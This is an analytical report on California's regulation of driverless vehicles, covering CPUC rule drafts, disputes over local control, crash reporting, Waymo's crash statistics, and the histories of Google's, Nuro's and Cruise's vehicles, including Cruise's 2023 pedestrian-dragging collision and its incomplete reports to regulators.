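The first set of changes, in Commissioner Baker's draft of September 4, 2026, is mostly procedural. The commission was still working on the new rules at the end of October. The terms given here come from the CPUC's draft, which the commissioners could amend before voting and which had no legal effect until they approved it.

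An exemption in a pilot program lasts 12 months, and staff can renew it once, but pilots often run longer than that. In a deployment program, only the commission itself can grant an exemption, even when nobody objects. Baker proposed letting staff decide the kinds of request that companies have already made, and letting an exemption last as long as the underlying authorization. The exemption for vehicles with manufacturer plates would remain limited to pilots. Those plates are meant for testing and demonstration, so a company in a deployment program has to register its vehicles commercially.

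The existing rules don't set out how a company regains its CPUC authority after the DMV lifts a suspension. The 2018 decision that created the pilots requires the commission to decide that it is safe to resume, but the 2020 decision has no such step for deployment. Baker would let staff restore the authority once the company shows it has fixed the problem, and refer difficult cases to the commissioners. Waymo had asked for staff to have this power. San Francisco's transportation agency wanted to limit it to drivered pilots suspended for reasons unrelated to safety or to misleading customers or the commission.

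The CPUC publishes the operational design domain only for driverless deployment. Baker would have it do the same for driverless pilots and drivered deployment, with a map and the permitted hours, road types, weather and speeds. Tesla objected that operational design domains contain trade secrets. The DMV already posts most of this information for driverless fleets, so the change would reveal little that competitors can't already find.

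**New vehicles.** A company that adds a new model to a driverless deployment service would need a Tier 2 letter with a revised safety plan and a plan for informing passengers and getting their consent. Existing rules require it to show passengers a photograph of the vehicle. Waymo, Zoox and Volkswagen opposed further notice requirements for vehicles without manual controls. Tesla accepted advance notice but opposed a consent requirement. Baker left larger questions about these vehicles for later because there is little data on how they affect passengers.

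The airport provisions matter more to Waymo's competitors than to Waymo, which can already serve any airport that agrees. Under the draft, a company in Zoox's position would need written permission from the airport, DMV approval for the airport's roads, and a safety plan that covers the risks of picking up and dropping off passengers there before it could offer free airport rides. Staff would then have to confirm in writing that the documents were complete.

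To serve a second airport, the company could attest that its existing plan covers the new site. A company already running a paid driverless service at an airport could continue operating but would have 30 days to add airport risks to its plan. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance had asked for much tighter limits, including a ban on access to the terminals and a moratorium on commercial service until the commission resolved the main issues in the rulemaking.

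Baker also rejected a request from the Los Angeles Department of Transportation that companies file a new 30-day attestation before driving on new types of road, such as freeways. Baker reasoned that a company already carrying passengers had the experience the attestation was meant to guarantee. The request looks more reasonable after November, because Waymo's trouble in construction zones shows that experience on city streets isn't enough to predict how a system will handle freeways. But a 30-day attestation probably wouldn't have prevented the trouble, since Waymo's cars were already on freeways by May and were still driving into closures in November.

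### The dispute over local control

Many California cities want the power to refuse a robotaxi service or set conditions for it. The commission considered the idea when it created the deployment programs in 2020 and declined to give cities a veto. Waymo relied on that decision when it replied to San Diego's protest in February 2026, arguing that local vetoes would lead to rules that differ from city to city and that its opponents were trying to reargue a settled question.

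The companies' argument has some merit in a region like the Bay Area, where an ordinary trip can cross several city boundaries. If each city could set its own hours or fleet limits, a robotaxi might become illegal partway through a ride. But this is an argument against giving cities a full veto, and they have asked for several lesser measures. San Francisco's county transportation authority wanted advance notice of changes to where the cars may drive. Los Angeles and San Francisco both wanted those changes made public in the pilot programs as well as in deployment, and Baker's draft partly grants this request.

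Cities also point out that stalled cars block their buses and trolleys, and that their own police and fire crews have to respond. *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reports that San Diego officials called again for local control in November, after the freeway ban and an incident at a trolley station. The ban can support either side. The DMV acted within six days of the Highway 101 incident, which suggests that the state can respond quickly. But it acted on freeways, where the state's own highway patrol was involved, and most of the cities' complaints are about local streets.

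The advisory committee that represents San Diego's taxi trade told the CPUC that robotaxis would cost jobs and threaten small operators. It also complained of unequal treatment, since local regulators oversee taxis but few app-based services. On October 29, 2026, Uber and Lyft drivers joined public employees in a rally outside a commission meeting in San Francisco, chanting "Our streets! Our safety! Our say", according to KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles*. Several locals of the Service Employees International Union want suspended companies to need both local and state approval before they can operate again.

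A city with a veto could use it to protect drivers' jobs as well as keep its streets clear. This is probably the companies' biggest worry, but it isn't a reason to ignore the safety complaints.

KQED reported that state lawmakers were among those pressing the commission for tighter rules, while State Assemblymember Josh Hoover and U.S. Representative Young Kim wrote in support of Waymo's 2026 expansion.

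In that case, the commission received 29 letters in favor and two protests. The supporters included chambers of commerce, business groups, Mothers Against Drunk Driving, the California Bicycle Coalition and organizations of blind people. They argued that Waymo would reduce collisions and drunk driving and give people who can't drive a way to get around. *Robotaxis Make Headway in California*, an op-ed from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the progress in a state it regards as notorious for slow permitting.

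The number of letters is a poor guide to public opinion, because many supporters described Waymo's work with their communities, so some already had a relationship with the company. The groups representing blind people have the most specific case, because a driverless taxi could give their members a kind of independence that they can't get from owning a car. It is less certain that the cars will suit everyone with a disability. An op-ed on Streetsblog California argued that the commission should have encouraged accessible design from the beginning of the industry, since adapting vehicles later is expensive and tends to fail.

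Baker's draft doesn't address local control, although CPUC staff had referred San Diego to the rulemaking. The proceeding would stay open after the commissioners adopted that first set of changes.

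## Crash and incident reporting, and what the numbers can show

The incident reports that San Francisco cited against Waymo in 2023 came from residents and city workers. Companies must also file their own records with three agencies. NHTSA collects crash reports nationwide. The DMV collects the same reports for California, along with data on stalled cars and miles driven, and the CPUC collects data on the passenger service.

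### The three reporting streams

NHTSA first ordered companies to report crashes in 2021. The current order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025, and runs until April 2028. It applies only to companies that NHTSA names. The agency expects about 110 of them to file about 9,600 reports a year, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* (2026).

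The order defines a crash as any physical impact that causes or allegedly causes damage, injury or death. A robotaxi that makes another car swerve into a lamppost is involved in a crash even if nothing touches the robotaxi. The company must report a crash if its automated driving system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended.

| Stream | What triggers a report | Deadline | What is public | What may be withheld |
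|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, serious crashes | A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a towed vehicle, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Five days after the company learns of the crash | Data files, updated monthly | Personal information; on request, the system version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and parts of the narrative |
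| NHTSA, lesser crashes | Damage likely to exceed $1,000, or less if the robotaxi hit something or was the only vehicle involved | The 15th of the following month | As above | As above |
| DMV, collisions | Any of these crashes in California | The federal deadlines | No publication schedule in the reporting rules | The DMV receives the full report; its reporting rules list no fields to withhold from the public |
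| DMV, operations of deployed robotaxis | Each quarter: immobilized vehicles and miles driven | The last day of March, June, September and December | As for DMV collisions | As for DMV collisions |
| CPUC, passenger service | Each quarter: trips, miles and accessibility | Quarterly | Public versions of the reports | Material the commission agrees to keep confidential |

The $1,000 threshold removes some trivial bumps from the federal data. If another driver taps a stationary robotaxi and does $500 of damage, the company doesn't have to report it.

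The order also covers driver-assistance systems, but companies do not have to report crashes involving those systems if the only result was property damage or a tow. Tesla's Bay Area service, in which human drivers use Full Self-Driving, appears to fall under these looser rules. Its reported crash count would therefore be lower than Waymo's even if the two services had identical crashes.

Crash counts are a poor basis for comparing companies, as NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains. Companies don't have to tell the agency how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive, so a company with a large fleet and a good record can report more crashes than one with a small fleet and a bad record. Two companies may also report the same crash if they have different information about it.

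A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. Regulators still depend heavily on companies' candor, as Cruise's incomplete disclosure in 2023 showed.

Even if NHTSA rescinds its crash-reporting order, companies must keep reporting crashes to the California DMV under the order's June 2025 terms. The DMV can also demand video and sensor data. Each deployed vehicle must record at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep that recording for three years.

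NHTSA showed no sign in 2026 of planning to drop the order. In May it sought approval to keep collecting the reports, and Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supported mandatory reporting as essential to the agency's work. PolicyRisk reports that NHTSA also wants to avoid differing state reporting formats. California's crash rule fits that aim because it adopts the federal report, but the state's quarterly reports go beyond the federal one.

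The CPUC's 2020 decision requires companies to report where trips begin and end, how many miles the cars travel with and without passengers, how many wheelchair-accessible rides they provide, and how well they serve disadvantaged communities. The DMV's new rules do not change the CPUC's requirements, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech.

Crash reports wouldn't necessarily have revealed the problem that got Waymo barred from California's freeways, because a company has no crash to report when its car drives into a construction zone and hits nothing. A fleet that repeatedly drives dangerously can still have a clean crash record through luck.

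### Disengagements and what replaced them

For years, the DMV's best-known safety figure was the number of disengagements. Companies testing autonomous vehicles reported each time the system switched off because it detected a failure or the safety driver had to take over to avoid danger. Newspapers ranked companies by miles per disengagement.

A company that tested on quiet suburban roads would rank better than one that tested downtown, even if its software was worse, because it would report fewer disengagements. Each company also had to judge which takeovers had been necessary for safety. A cautious safety driver who took over early made the company's record look worse than one who waited to see whether the car would correct itself, even though waiting put people nearby at some risk.

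Disengagements also don't work as a measure for a driverless service, because nobody is in the car to take over. They can't be used to compare a driverless fleet with a supervised one, or either with human drivers, who have no disengagements.

The 2026 rules replace disengagement reporting with several measures. One is immobilizations, when a driverless vehicle gets stuck, which cities have complained about most. San Francisco's SFMTA welcomed the extra details that the California DMV added to these reports while drafting the rules. Another measure, system failures, is closer to the old disengagements, but for deployed vehicles the DMV asks about failures that made a person in the driver's seat take over. This suits a private car that sometimes hands control back to its owner, but the DMV learns little from it about robotaxis.

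Hard braking can be a sign of good or bad driving. A car may brake hard because a child has run into the road or because it has mistaken a plastic bag for a child. The deployment rules require information about hard braking only in the permit application, so the DMV can use it to decide whether to approve a fleet but doesn't get regular updates afterwards.

The quarterly mileage report may be the most useful, because companies must state how many autonomous miles each vehicle drove. The DMV can use that mileage to turn counts of crashes and stalled cars into rates. NHTSA can't calculate these rates from the data it collects.

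### Waymo's crash rates and the human benchmark

Only Waymo has driven far enough without a safety driver to allow a detailed comparison with people. Kusano and colleagues (2024) compared its crashes over 7.1 million driverless miles with human crash rates. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), they found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer crashes reported to police. A second study by Kusano and colleagues (2025) covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into 11 types. Waymo reported 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, 92% fewer involving pedestrians, 82% fewer involving cyclists, and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists.

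Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. About 55% of those miles were in California. Waymo counts each of its vehicles involved in a crash, regardless of fault, and includes injuries to anyone inside or outside its cars. A "serious" injury is one that police classify as incapacitating in their crash report.

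| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The intervals show how much of each result could be due to chance. They come from a standard Poisson calculation, which treats crashes as rare, independent events, and they assume the human rates are exact. Waymo's percentages imply about 183 injury crashes, 80 airbag crashes and three serious crashes, compared with about 58 serious crashes for human drivers. The interval for serious crashes is the widest because there were so few, but even its lower end is a large improvement.

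The improvement varies widely by type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from human drivers. For front-to-rear collisions, the figures were 88 and 169, a reduction of 48%. These collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. In many of them, a person may have driven into the back of a robotaxi, but the figures don't show who was at fault. A robotaxi could also contribute to such a crash by braking unexpectedly.

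*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types among driverless cars with that among human drivers. The comparison doesn't require mileage, so it is useful for fleets that don't publish any, but it can't show whether crashes have become rarer. For example, if intersection crashes nearly disappear, rear-end crashes can become a larger share of the total even if their own rate falls.

Liability insurance claims offer some evidence about fault because people file them against drivers they hold responsible. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the general driving population, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with people driving recent models with driver-assistance features. The reinsurance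 company Swiss Re led this research in collaboration with Waymo.

### Objections to the comparison

Waymo was involved in nearly all of this work, which is a fair reason for caution. The company chose the outcomes and the method, and it has a stake in the results. However, the two Kusano studies appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, and Waymo publishes its data, including each crash's federal report number, so that others can repeat the calculations. Outsiders can check the crashes against NHTSA's files, but they rely on Waymo for the mileage. For California, the DMV's new quarterly reports give at least one regulator a mileage figure to compare with Waymo's.

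The human figures have the opposite problem because many crashes go unreported. Based on a national estimate, Waymo assumes that police records omit 32% of human injury crashes, and it raises the benchmark accordingly. The share may differ in Waymo's cities. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo doesn't adjust the benchmarks for airbag and serious-injury crashes. If some of those also go unreported, its advantage in those categories is larger than the table shows.

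Missing police reports could also make Waymo's safety record look better than it is. If the company can't get a report in time, it marks the case "unknown", and the case doesn't count as a serious crash. There are so few serious crashes that a few uncounted cases could affect the result, but if the true number were six instead of three, the reduction would still be about 90%.

The size of the benefit depends more on the choice of city than on these corrections. Waymo's injury crash rate is 90% below the human benchmark in San Francisco and 65% below it in Los Angeles. Waymo's rates in the two cities are fairly close, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles. Most of the difference comes from the benchmark, which is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's overall rate would still be about 66% below Phoenix's benchmark of 1.95, the lowest of the five.

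Within each city, Waymo weights the human rate by where its cars drive, because crowded districts have more crashes than quiet ones. It can't do the same for time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. None of its cities gets much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also pointed out that its cars drive only on urban roads it has already mapped. The findings therefore apply to mapped city streets in mild climates. Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has driven too few miles on them.

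Critics can also question whether the average driver is the right standard. The average includes drunk, distracted and exhausted people, and a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a taxi wants a comparison with sober professionals. Waymo replies that comparing its cars with the average shows how adding them to existing traffic affects safety, and that no public data give crash rates for taxi drivers across a wide range of outcomes. Chen and Shladover (2024) did make a smaller-scale comparison of Uber drivers with Waymo and Cruise in San Francisco. For now, the evidence that Waymo is safer than the average local driver is much stronger than the evidence that it is safer than a good driver.

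Robotaxis also drive empty part of the time, which must lower the injury rate somewhat because there is nobody inside to injure. But airbags can deploy in an empty car, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82% as injury crashes, so empty cars can't explain much of the result.

Waymo's figures pool all the miles since the service began, so if a software update made the cars less safe, millions of earlier miles could hide the change for months. The injury reduction was 80% at 7.1 million miles and 82% at 271.3 million. This suggests stability, but Waymo refined its benchmark in between, and the later total includes the earlier miles.

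Some crash-rate comparisons make robotaxis look less safe than they are. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a national baseline of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. In that baseline, a collision between two cars is one crash, while a robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes. Counting vehicles raises the national figure to about 3.3. A fleet exactly as safe as the average driver could therefore look more than 50% worse if compared with the 2.1 figure.

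### How many miles a safety claim needs

Deaths are so rare that even Waymo has barely driven enough miles for anyone to draw conclusions about them.

Suppose a fleet has a true rate of *r* fatal crashes per mile and drives *n* miles. On average it will have *rn* fatal crashes, and under the Poisson model the chance of having none is e^(−*rn*). If it has none, the 95% upper bound on *r* is the rate at which that chance is 5%. Setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 0.05 gives *rn* = 3.0, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

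*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* gives a US road death rate of 1.13 per 100 million miles for 2018 and about 1.34 for 2022. To bring the 95% upper bound on its own death rate down to 1.1, roughly the 2018 rate, a fleet must drive about 273 million miles without a fatal crash (3 ÷ 1.1 per 100 million). For the 2022 rate, it would need about 224 million.

The same rule gives much smaller requirements for more common outcomes. This table uses Waymo's human benchmarks for the first three rows and the national death rate for the last.

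| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without a single such crash |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.011 | 273 million |

These are minimums, because every crash raises the requirement. After one fatal crash, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the fleet needs about 431 million miles. After two, it becomes 6.3, and the requirement rises to about 572 million. Even a fleet with a true death rate 80% below the human one would have a 45% chance of failing the test by having at least one fatal crash in its first 273 million miles.

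Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles through June 2026, just short of the threshold. It was adding more than 15 million a month, so it should have crossed the threshold in July and reached roughly 350 million miles by December. But the threshold applies only if there have been no fatal crashes, and Waymo doesn't list those separately. It reports about three crashes with a serious injury or death, so probably between zero and three were fatal. If none were, the upper bound on its fatal crash rate at the end of June was about 1.1 per 100 million miles, the same as the human rate. With one fatal crash the bound was 1.7, and with three it was 2.9.

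Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to show a statistically significant difference in deaths. The national death rate is a rough standard because it covers freeways and rural roads and counts people killed, not vehicles in fatal crashes. Waymo can claim fewer injury, airbag and serious-injury crashes than the average driver on the city streets it serves. Its much lower rate of serious crashes makes a lower death rate likely but doesn't prove it.

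Zoox and Tesla have no public record of driverless miles and outcomes as detailed as Waymo's, so their maximum mileage can only be estimated roughly from fleet size. If each of Zoox's 105 recalled vehicles drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would cover about 3.8 million miles a year. That could be enough to show a lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers have, provided Zoox published its mileage and someone compiled a human benchmark for the streets it uses. It would not be enough to show a lower rate of serious injuries. Even with no fatal crashes, the upper bound on Zoox's death rate would be about 70 times the human rate.

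Tesla began commercial service with the Cybercab in Austin on September 3, 2026, using what NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes as a small number of vehicles. Fifty cars driving 100 miles a day would have covered about 465,000 miles by December 5, too few to support even a claim about minor injuries. If all of the roughly 1,000 Cybercabs in NHTSA's file had driven that much from the first day, the total would be 9.3 million miles, still short of the minimum for serious injuries. Tesla can't make up the shortfall with miles its customers drive using Full Self-Driving, because those reflect the combined performance of the software and a supervising human.

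Waymo's results come from different software, sensors and vehicles, so neither company can rely on them. Waymo's passengers also ride in conventional cars, so its injury figures are weak evidence of how well a cabin like Zoox's, with two facing rows of seats, would protect people in a serious crash.

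## Earlier vehicles designed without controls: Google, Nuro and Cruise

Waymo's cars have steering wheels, but the Google project that became Waymo once planned to build cars without them. Nuro, a delivery company, and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, later designed vehicles without manual controls too. None of the three vehicles carried a paying passenger.

### Google's prototype

In May 2014 Google announced it would build 100 cars with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, as Kopytoff reported in *Google to build self-driving car* (2014). The two-seater it showed that month was a mock-up without real headlights, according to Fortune (2014), and Google finished the first full prototype in December.

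California had no permit for a car without a steering wheel or pedals. The DMV's September 2014 testing rules required a driver capable of "immediate physical control," Reason reported in *California DMV Not Cool with Google's Steering Wheel-Free Car*. Google said it would fit a small, temporary steering wheel and pedals for testing, 9to5Google reported. Google still planned to use removable controls as it prepared to take the prototypes onto public roads in 2015, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Driverless Test Cars to Have Steering Wheels, Brakes* (2015).

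The rule was reasonable because nobody had yet shown that the system could drive safely alone, and removable controls were a fairly cheap way to comply. But Google couldn't run the car in California as designed. The DMV didn't allow driverless testing until 2018, and by then Waymo had abandoned the prototype.

Waymo retired the prototypes in June 2017 and concentrated on adapted Chrysler Pacifica minivans. The prototypes could go no faster than 25 miles per hour. The minivans could keep up with ordinary traffic, and Chrysler was already mass-producing them. These advantages explain Waymo's decision better than California's rules, which required the prototypes to have a steering wheel.

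### Nuro's delivery vehicle

Nuro's R2 carried groceries and other goods and had no seats. Its low speed made federal approval much easier. NHTSA classes a light four-wheeled vehicle with a top speed of 20 to 25 miles per hour as a "low-speed vehicle," a category it created in 1998 for the golf-cart-sized electric cars used in planned communities. An ordinary car must meet many Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), but when Nuro applied, a low-speed vehicle had to meet only one, which didn't require a steering wheel or pedals.

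Nuro therefore needed exemptions for only three features, which NHTSA's *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* (2020) discusses. Mirrors help a human driver see, but the R2 used cameras and other sensors instead. Windshield glass has to protect the people behind it, and the R2 carried nobody. The backup camera's picture must disappear soon after a car leaves reverse so that it doesn't distract the driver, which was unnecessary in a vehicle without one.

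The law required NHTSA to decide whether an exempt R2 would be as safe as one that met the standard. Both versions would use the same automated driving system, so NHTSA did not judge how well the R2 drove. Several advocacy groups objected that Nuro had supplied too little information about the system. Their objection was reasonable as a matter of public safety, but NHTSA replied that the comparison didn't depend on driving ability. The agency said it might consider driving ability if a vehicle needed many more exemptions.

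The agency set conditions to address some of the risk. Nuro had to report any crash within 24 hours, report on its operations every 90 days, keep ownership of the vehicles, and be able to stop the whole fleet. It could build up to 2,500 exempt vehicles a year. Even this relatively easy case took almost 16 months, from October 23, 2018, to February 11, 2020.

In December 2019, the California DMV (2019) announced rules allowing autonomous delivery vehicles weighing less than 10,001 pounds on public roads. Nuro received a driverless testing permit in April 2020 and the state's first deployment permit of any kind on December 23. The deployment permit allowed it to charge for deliveries in nine cities in Santa Clara and San Mateo counties, according to Smart Cities Dive (2020). It limited Nuro to 25 miles per hour, fair weather and streets with speed limits of 35 or less, according to Choi's *Nuro's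 AVs Allowed to Deploy Commercially in California*. Because Nuro carried no passengers, it didn't need the CPUC's passenger permits.

Nuro planned to start the service with converted Toyota Priuses and add the R2 later, even though it already had the federal exemption. When California issued the deployment permit, less than 14 months remained of the two-year exemption, which expired on February 10, 2022. After that, Nuro could keep running vehicles it had already built under the exemption, but it needed a new exemption to build more.

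Nuro never built a large delivery service with the R2. In 2024 it switched from building its own vehicles to licensing its driving system to other companies, and in 2025 it announced a robotaxi with Uber and the carmaker Lucid. Like Waymo, it had moved to a vehicle with a steering wheel, in this case an ordinary Lucid SUV.

### Cruise's two petitions

GM bought Cruise in 2016, and in November 2017 it told investors it planned to launch a commercial robotaxi service in 2019. In January 2018 it asked NHTSA to exempt an adapted Chevrolet Bolt with no steering wheel, gear selector or pedals. GM wanted to build as many as 2,500 a year for two years. It argued that lives were lost with each day of delay in getting autonomous vehicles safely onto the road.

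NHTSA's *General Motors, LLC* shows why GM's application was a harder case than Nuro's. The car was an ordinary passenger vehicle that needed exemptions from parts of 16 standards. NHTSA would also have to compare a car driven entirely by software with one driven by a person, which it had never done for an exemption. The agency didn't ask for public comments until March 2019, about 14 months after GM applied.

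In July 2019, Cruise gave up on launching that year, saying it needed more testing before it could offer a driverless service in San Francisco. The exemption was also still pending.

In January 2020 Cruise unveiled the Origin, a purpose-built vehicle with sliding doors and facing seats like Zoox's. Later that year GM withdrew the Bolt petition before receiving a decision. Just Auto reported that Cruise said it would file a petition for the Origin in the coming months, but GM didn't file it until February 17, 2022.

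In the meantime, Cruise used Bolts that still had steering wheels. It began a driverless ride service in San Francisco in September 2021 and started charging in June 2022, almost two and a half years after the end of 2019. Even then, the paid service was limited to a small fleet at night.

The second petition asked for fewer exemptions. NHTSA's *General Motors* (2022) lists six standards, covering the gear display, windshield wipers, light controls, mirrors, sun visors and seat belt warnings. GM had originally named nine, but NHTSA said its March 2022 rule on protecting passengers in automated vehicles had made three unnecessary. The agency opened the petition for comment that July, five months after GM filed it.

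In August 2023, the City and County of San Francisco (2023) asked NHTSA to put conditions on any approval of Cruise's petition and to require data from Cruise on the new hazards that driverless operations were causing. The city said that, as far as it knew, no state or federal agency was collecting such data. The petition was still pending six weeks later, when a Cruise car struck and dragged a pedestrian.

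### The collision of October 2, 2023

The collision happened at 9:29 p.m. at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco. The Cruise car, an adapted Bolt with a steering wheel, had no one inside. A woman entered the crosswalk against the signal, crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled.

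*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) gives a timeline based on the investigators' reports. The times below are in seconds before or after the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

| Time | What happened | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk. | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane. The car has been accelerating because it predicted that she would be out of its way. | 13.5 mph |
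| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph. | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead. | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car sends commands to brake and steer. | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | It hits her and wrongly classifies the impact as a side collision. | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her. | Slowing |
| 1.78 | It stops. | 0 |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over, with her trapped underneath. | Up to 7.7 mph |
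| 5.8 | It detects a slipping wheel and begins to slow. | Slowing |
| 8.8 | It stops for good after dragging her about 20 feet. | 0 |

Cruise later described the first impact as unavoidable. Koopman disputes this, citing a calculation by Exponent, the engineering firm Cruise hired, that the car could have avoided the woman by braking as soon as she entered its lane. At that speed, the car would cover 21.5 feet in about 0.8 seconds. Many human drivers would take longer than that to reach the brake, but they might have slowed down two seconds earlier, when they saw the Nissan hit her. The Cruise car had tracked both the woman and the Nissan but didn't account for the possibility that they might collide.

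The dragging is harder to excuse. The car was programmed to pull out of traffic after some types of collision, which can prevent a second crash but is dangerous when someone is under the vehicle. The car had lost track of the woman just before impact, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. A map error also contributed by keeping the system from recognizing that the car was already in the outermost lane. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, which means the car behaved as Cruise had designed it to, and the design handled this situation badly.

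Remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving. According to Koopman, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet if the slipping wheel hadn't made it stop. The car had a steering wheel but nobody inside to use it, so the collision is evidence against Cruise's software and procedures, not against vehicles without controls.

### What Cruise told regulators

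Cruise (2024) gave the CPUC a report on its disclosures, written by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise had hired. An engineer described the dragging in an internal message at 3:45 a.m. on October 3. Leaders discussed it at meetings at 6:00 and 6:45, and more than 100 employees knew about it before the company first briefed officials at 10:05.

Cruise staff briefed the mayor's office, NHTSA and the DMV that morning. They played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but connection problems probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. The staff had planned to rely on the video and answer questions, so they didn't mention the dragging, and nobody asked about it. The video played properly only that afternoon, for San Francisco's transportation, police and fire departments, whose officials asked about the dragging.

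NHTSA received a copy of the video within hours, but the DMV waited ten days for one. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA, due one and ten days after the crash, left out the dragging. A paralegal was mainly responsible for preparing them. The CPUC said it didn't get a full account until October 19. A Cruise employee said they had offered the commission the video in a call on October 3, but the CPUC analyst who took the call denied this in a sworn statement.

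Cruise was also trying to correct early news reports that blamed its car and didn't mention the Nissan. It showed journalists a video that ended before its car hit the woman, and kept showing it after it had the full recording.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but found no proof that employees had meant to mislead officials. The firm interviewed 88 Cruise employees and contractors but none of the regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, pointed out that the firm's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that its report did not cover GM's internal discussions.

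Cruise's later admission makes the finding about intent look weaker. In November 2024 the company acknowledged giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, according to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The staff may have shown the video in good faith even if the written report was deliberately misleading, but the admission shows that the episode was not purely a technical problem.

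### Suspension and penalties

The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on October 24, 2023, 22 days after the collision. Cruise could still test in California with a safety driver. It soon halted driverless operations nationwide, and in November it recalled 950 vehicles to change how their software responded to such a collision.

The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) accused the company of misrepresenting safety information and also found that the vehicles weren't safe for public operation, so Quinn Emanuel was only partly right to call the suspension a "self-inflicted wound." Cruise might have lost its permits even if it had described the dragging at the first meeting, though it would have had a better chance of regaining them.

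The CPUC's authorization lapsed along with the DMV permits, and the commission began its own case over what Cruise had told it. Cruise offered to pay $75,000 and later settled with the commission for $112,500. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports (Chapman, 2024). According to NHTSA's consent order, Cruise amended four reports after reviewing its earlier filings, so the problem extended beyond one crash.

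In the criminal case, Cruise also received a $500,000 fine and entered a three-year agreement under which prosecutors deferred the charge, according to Claims Journal (2024). ABC News' *NHTSA closes preliminary investigation into General Motors' Cruise robotaxis* reported that NHTSA separately took no further action when it closed its inquiry into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians.

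The three payments totaled about $2.1 million. Pausing production of the Origin led to a far larger charge of $583 million for GM, according to Carrier Management (2024). GM also replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off almost a quarter of its staff, Fortune (2024) reported.

### What stopped the Origin

GM dropped the Origin in July 2024 and said Cruise would use the next generation of the Bolt instead. It stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business that December. The wait for federal approval, the collision and the cost could each explain the Origin's failure, but they mattered at different times.

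| Event | Date | Months after the Origin petition |
|---|---|---|
| GM files the petition | February 17, 2022 | 0 |
| NHTSA asks for public comments | July 21, 2022 | 5 |
| Cruise car drags a pedestrian | October 2, 2023 | 19 |
| DMV suspends the driverless permits | October 24, 2023 | 20 |
| GM drops the Origin; NHTSA has still not decided | July 23, 2024 | 29 |
| GM leaves the robotaxi business | December 2024 | 33 |

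When the collision happened, NHTSA had already held the petition for longer than the entire Nuro case took, so the collision can't have caused the delay up to that point. In March 2023 GM expected to start production within months, and GM Authority (2023) already described the lack of federal approval as an obstacle. Cruise then built hundreds of Origins that it had no federal permission to use in a paid service.

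GM caused some of the delay itself by withdrawing its first petition and taking more than a year to file the second. If it had applied as soon as it unveiled the Origin, and NHTSA had taken just as long, the 29 months would have ended in mid-2022. NHTSA still caused a considerable part of the delay, because it had GM's two petitions for a total of more than four years and decided neither.

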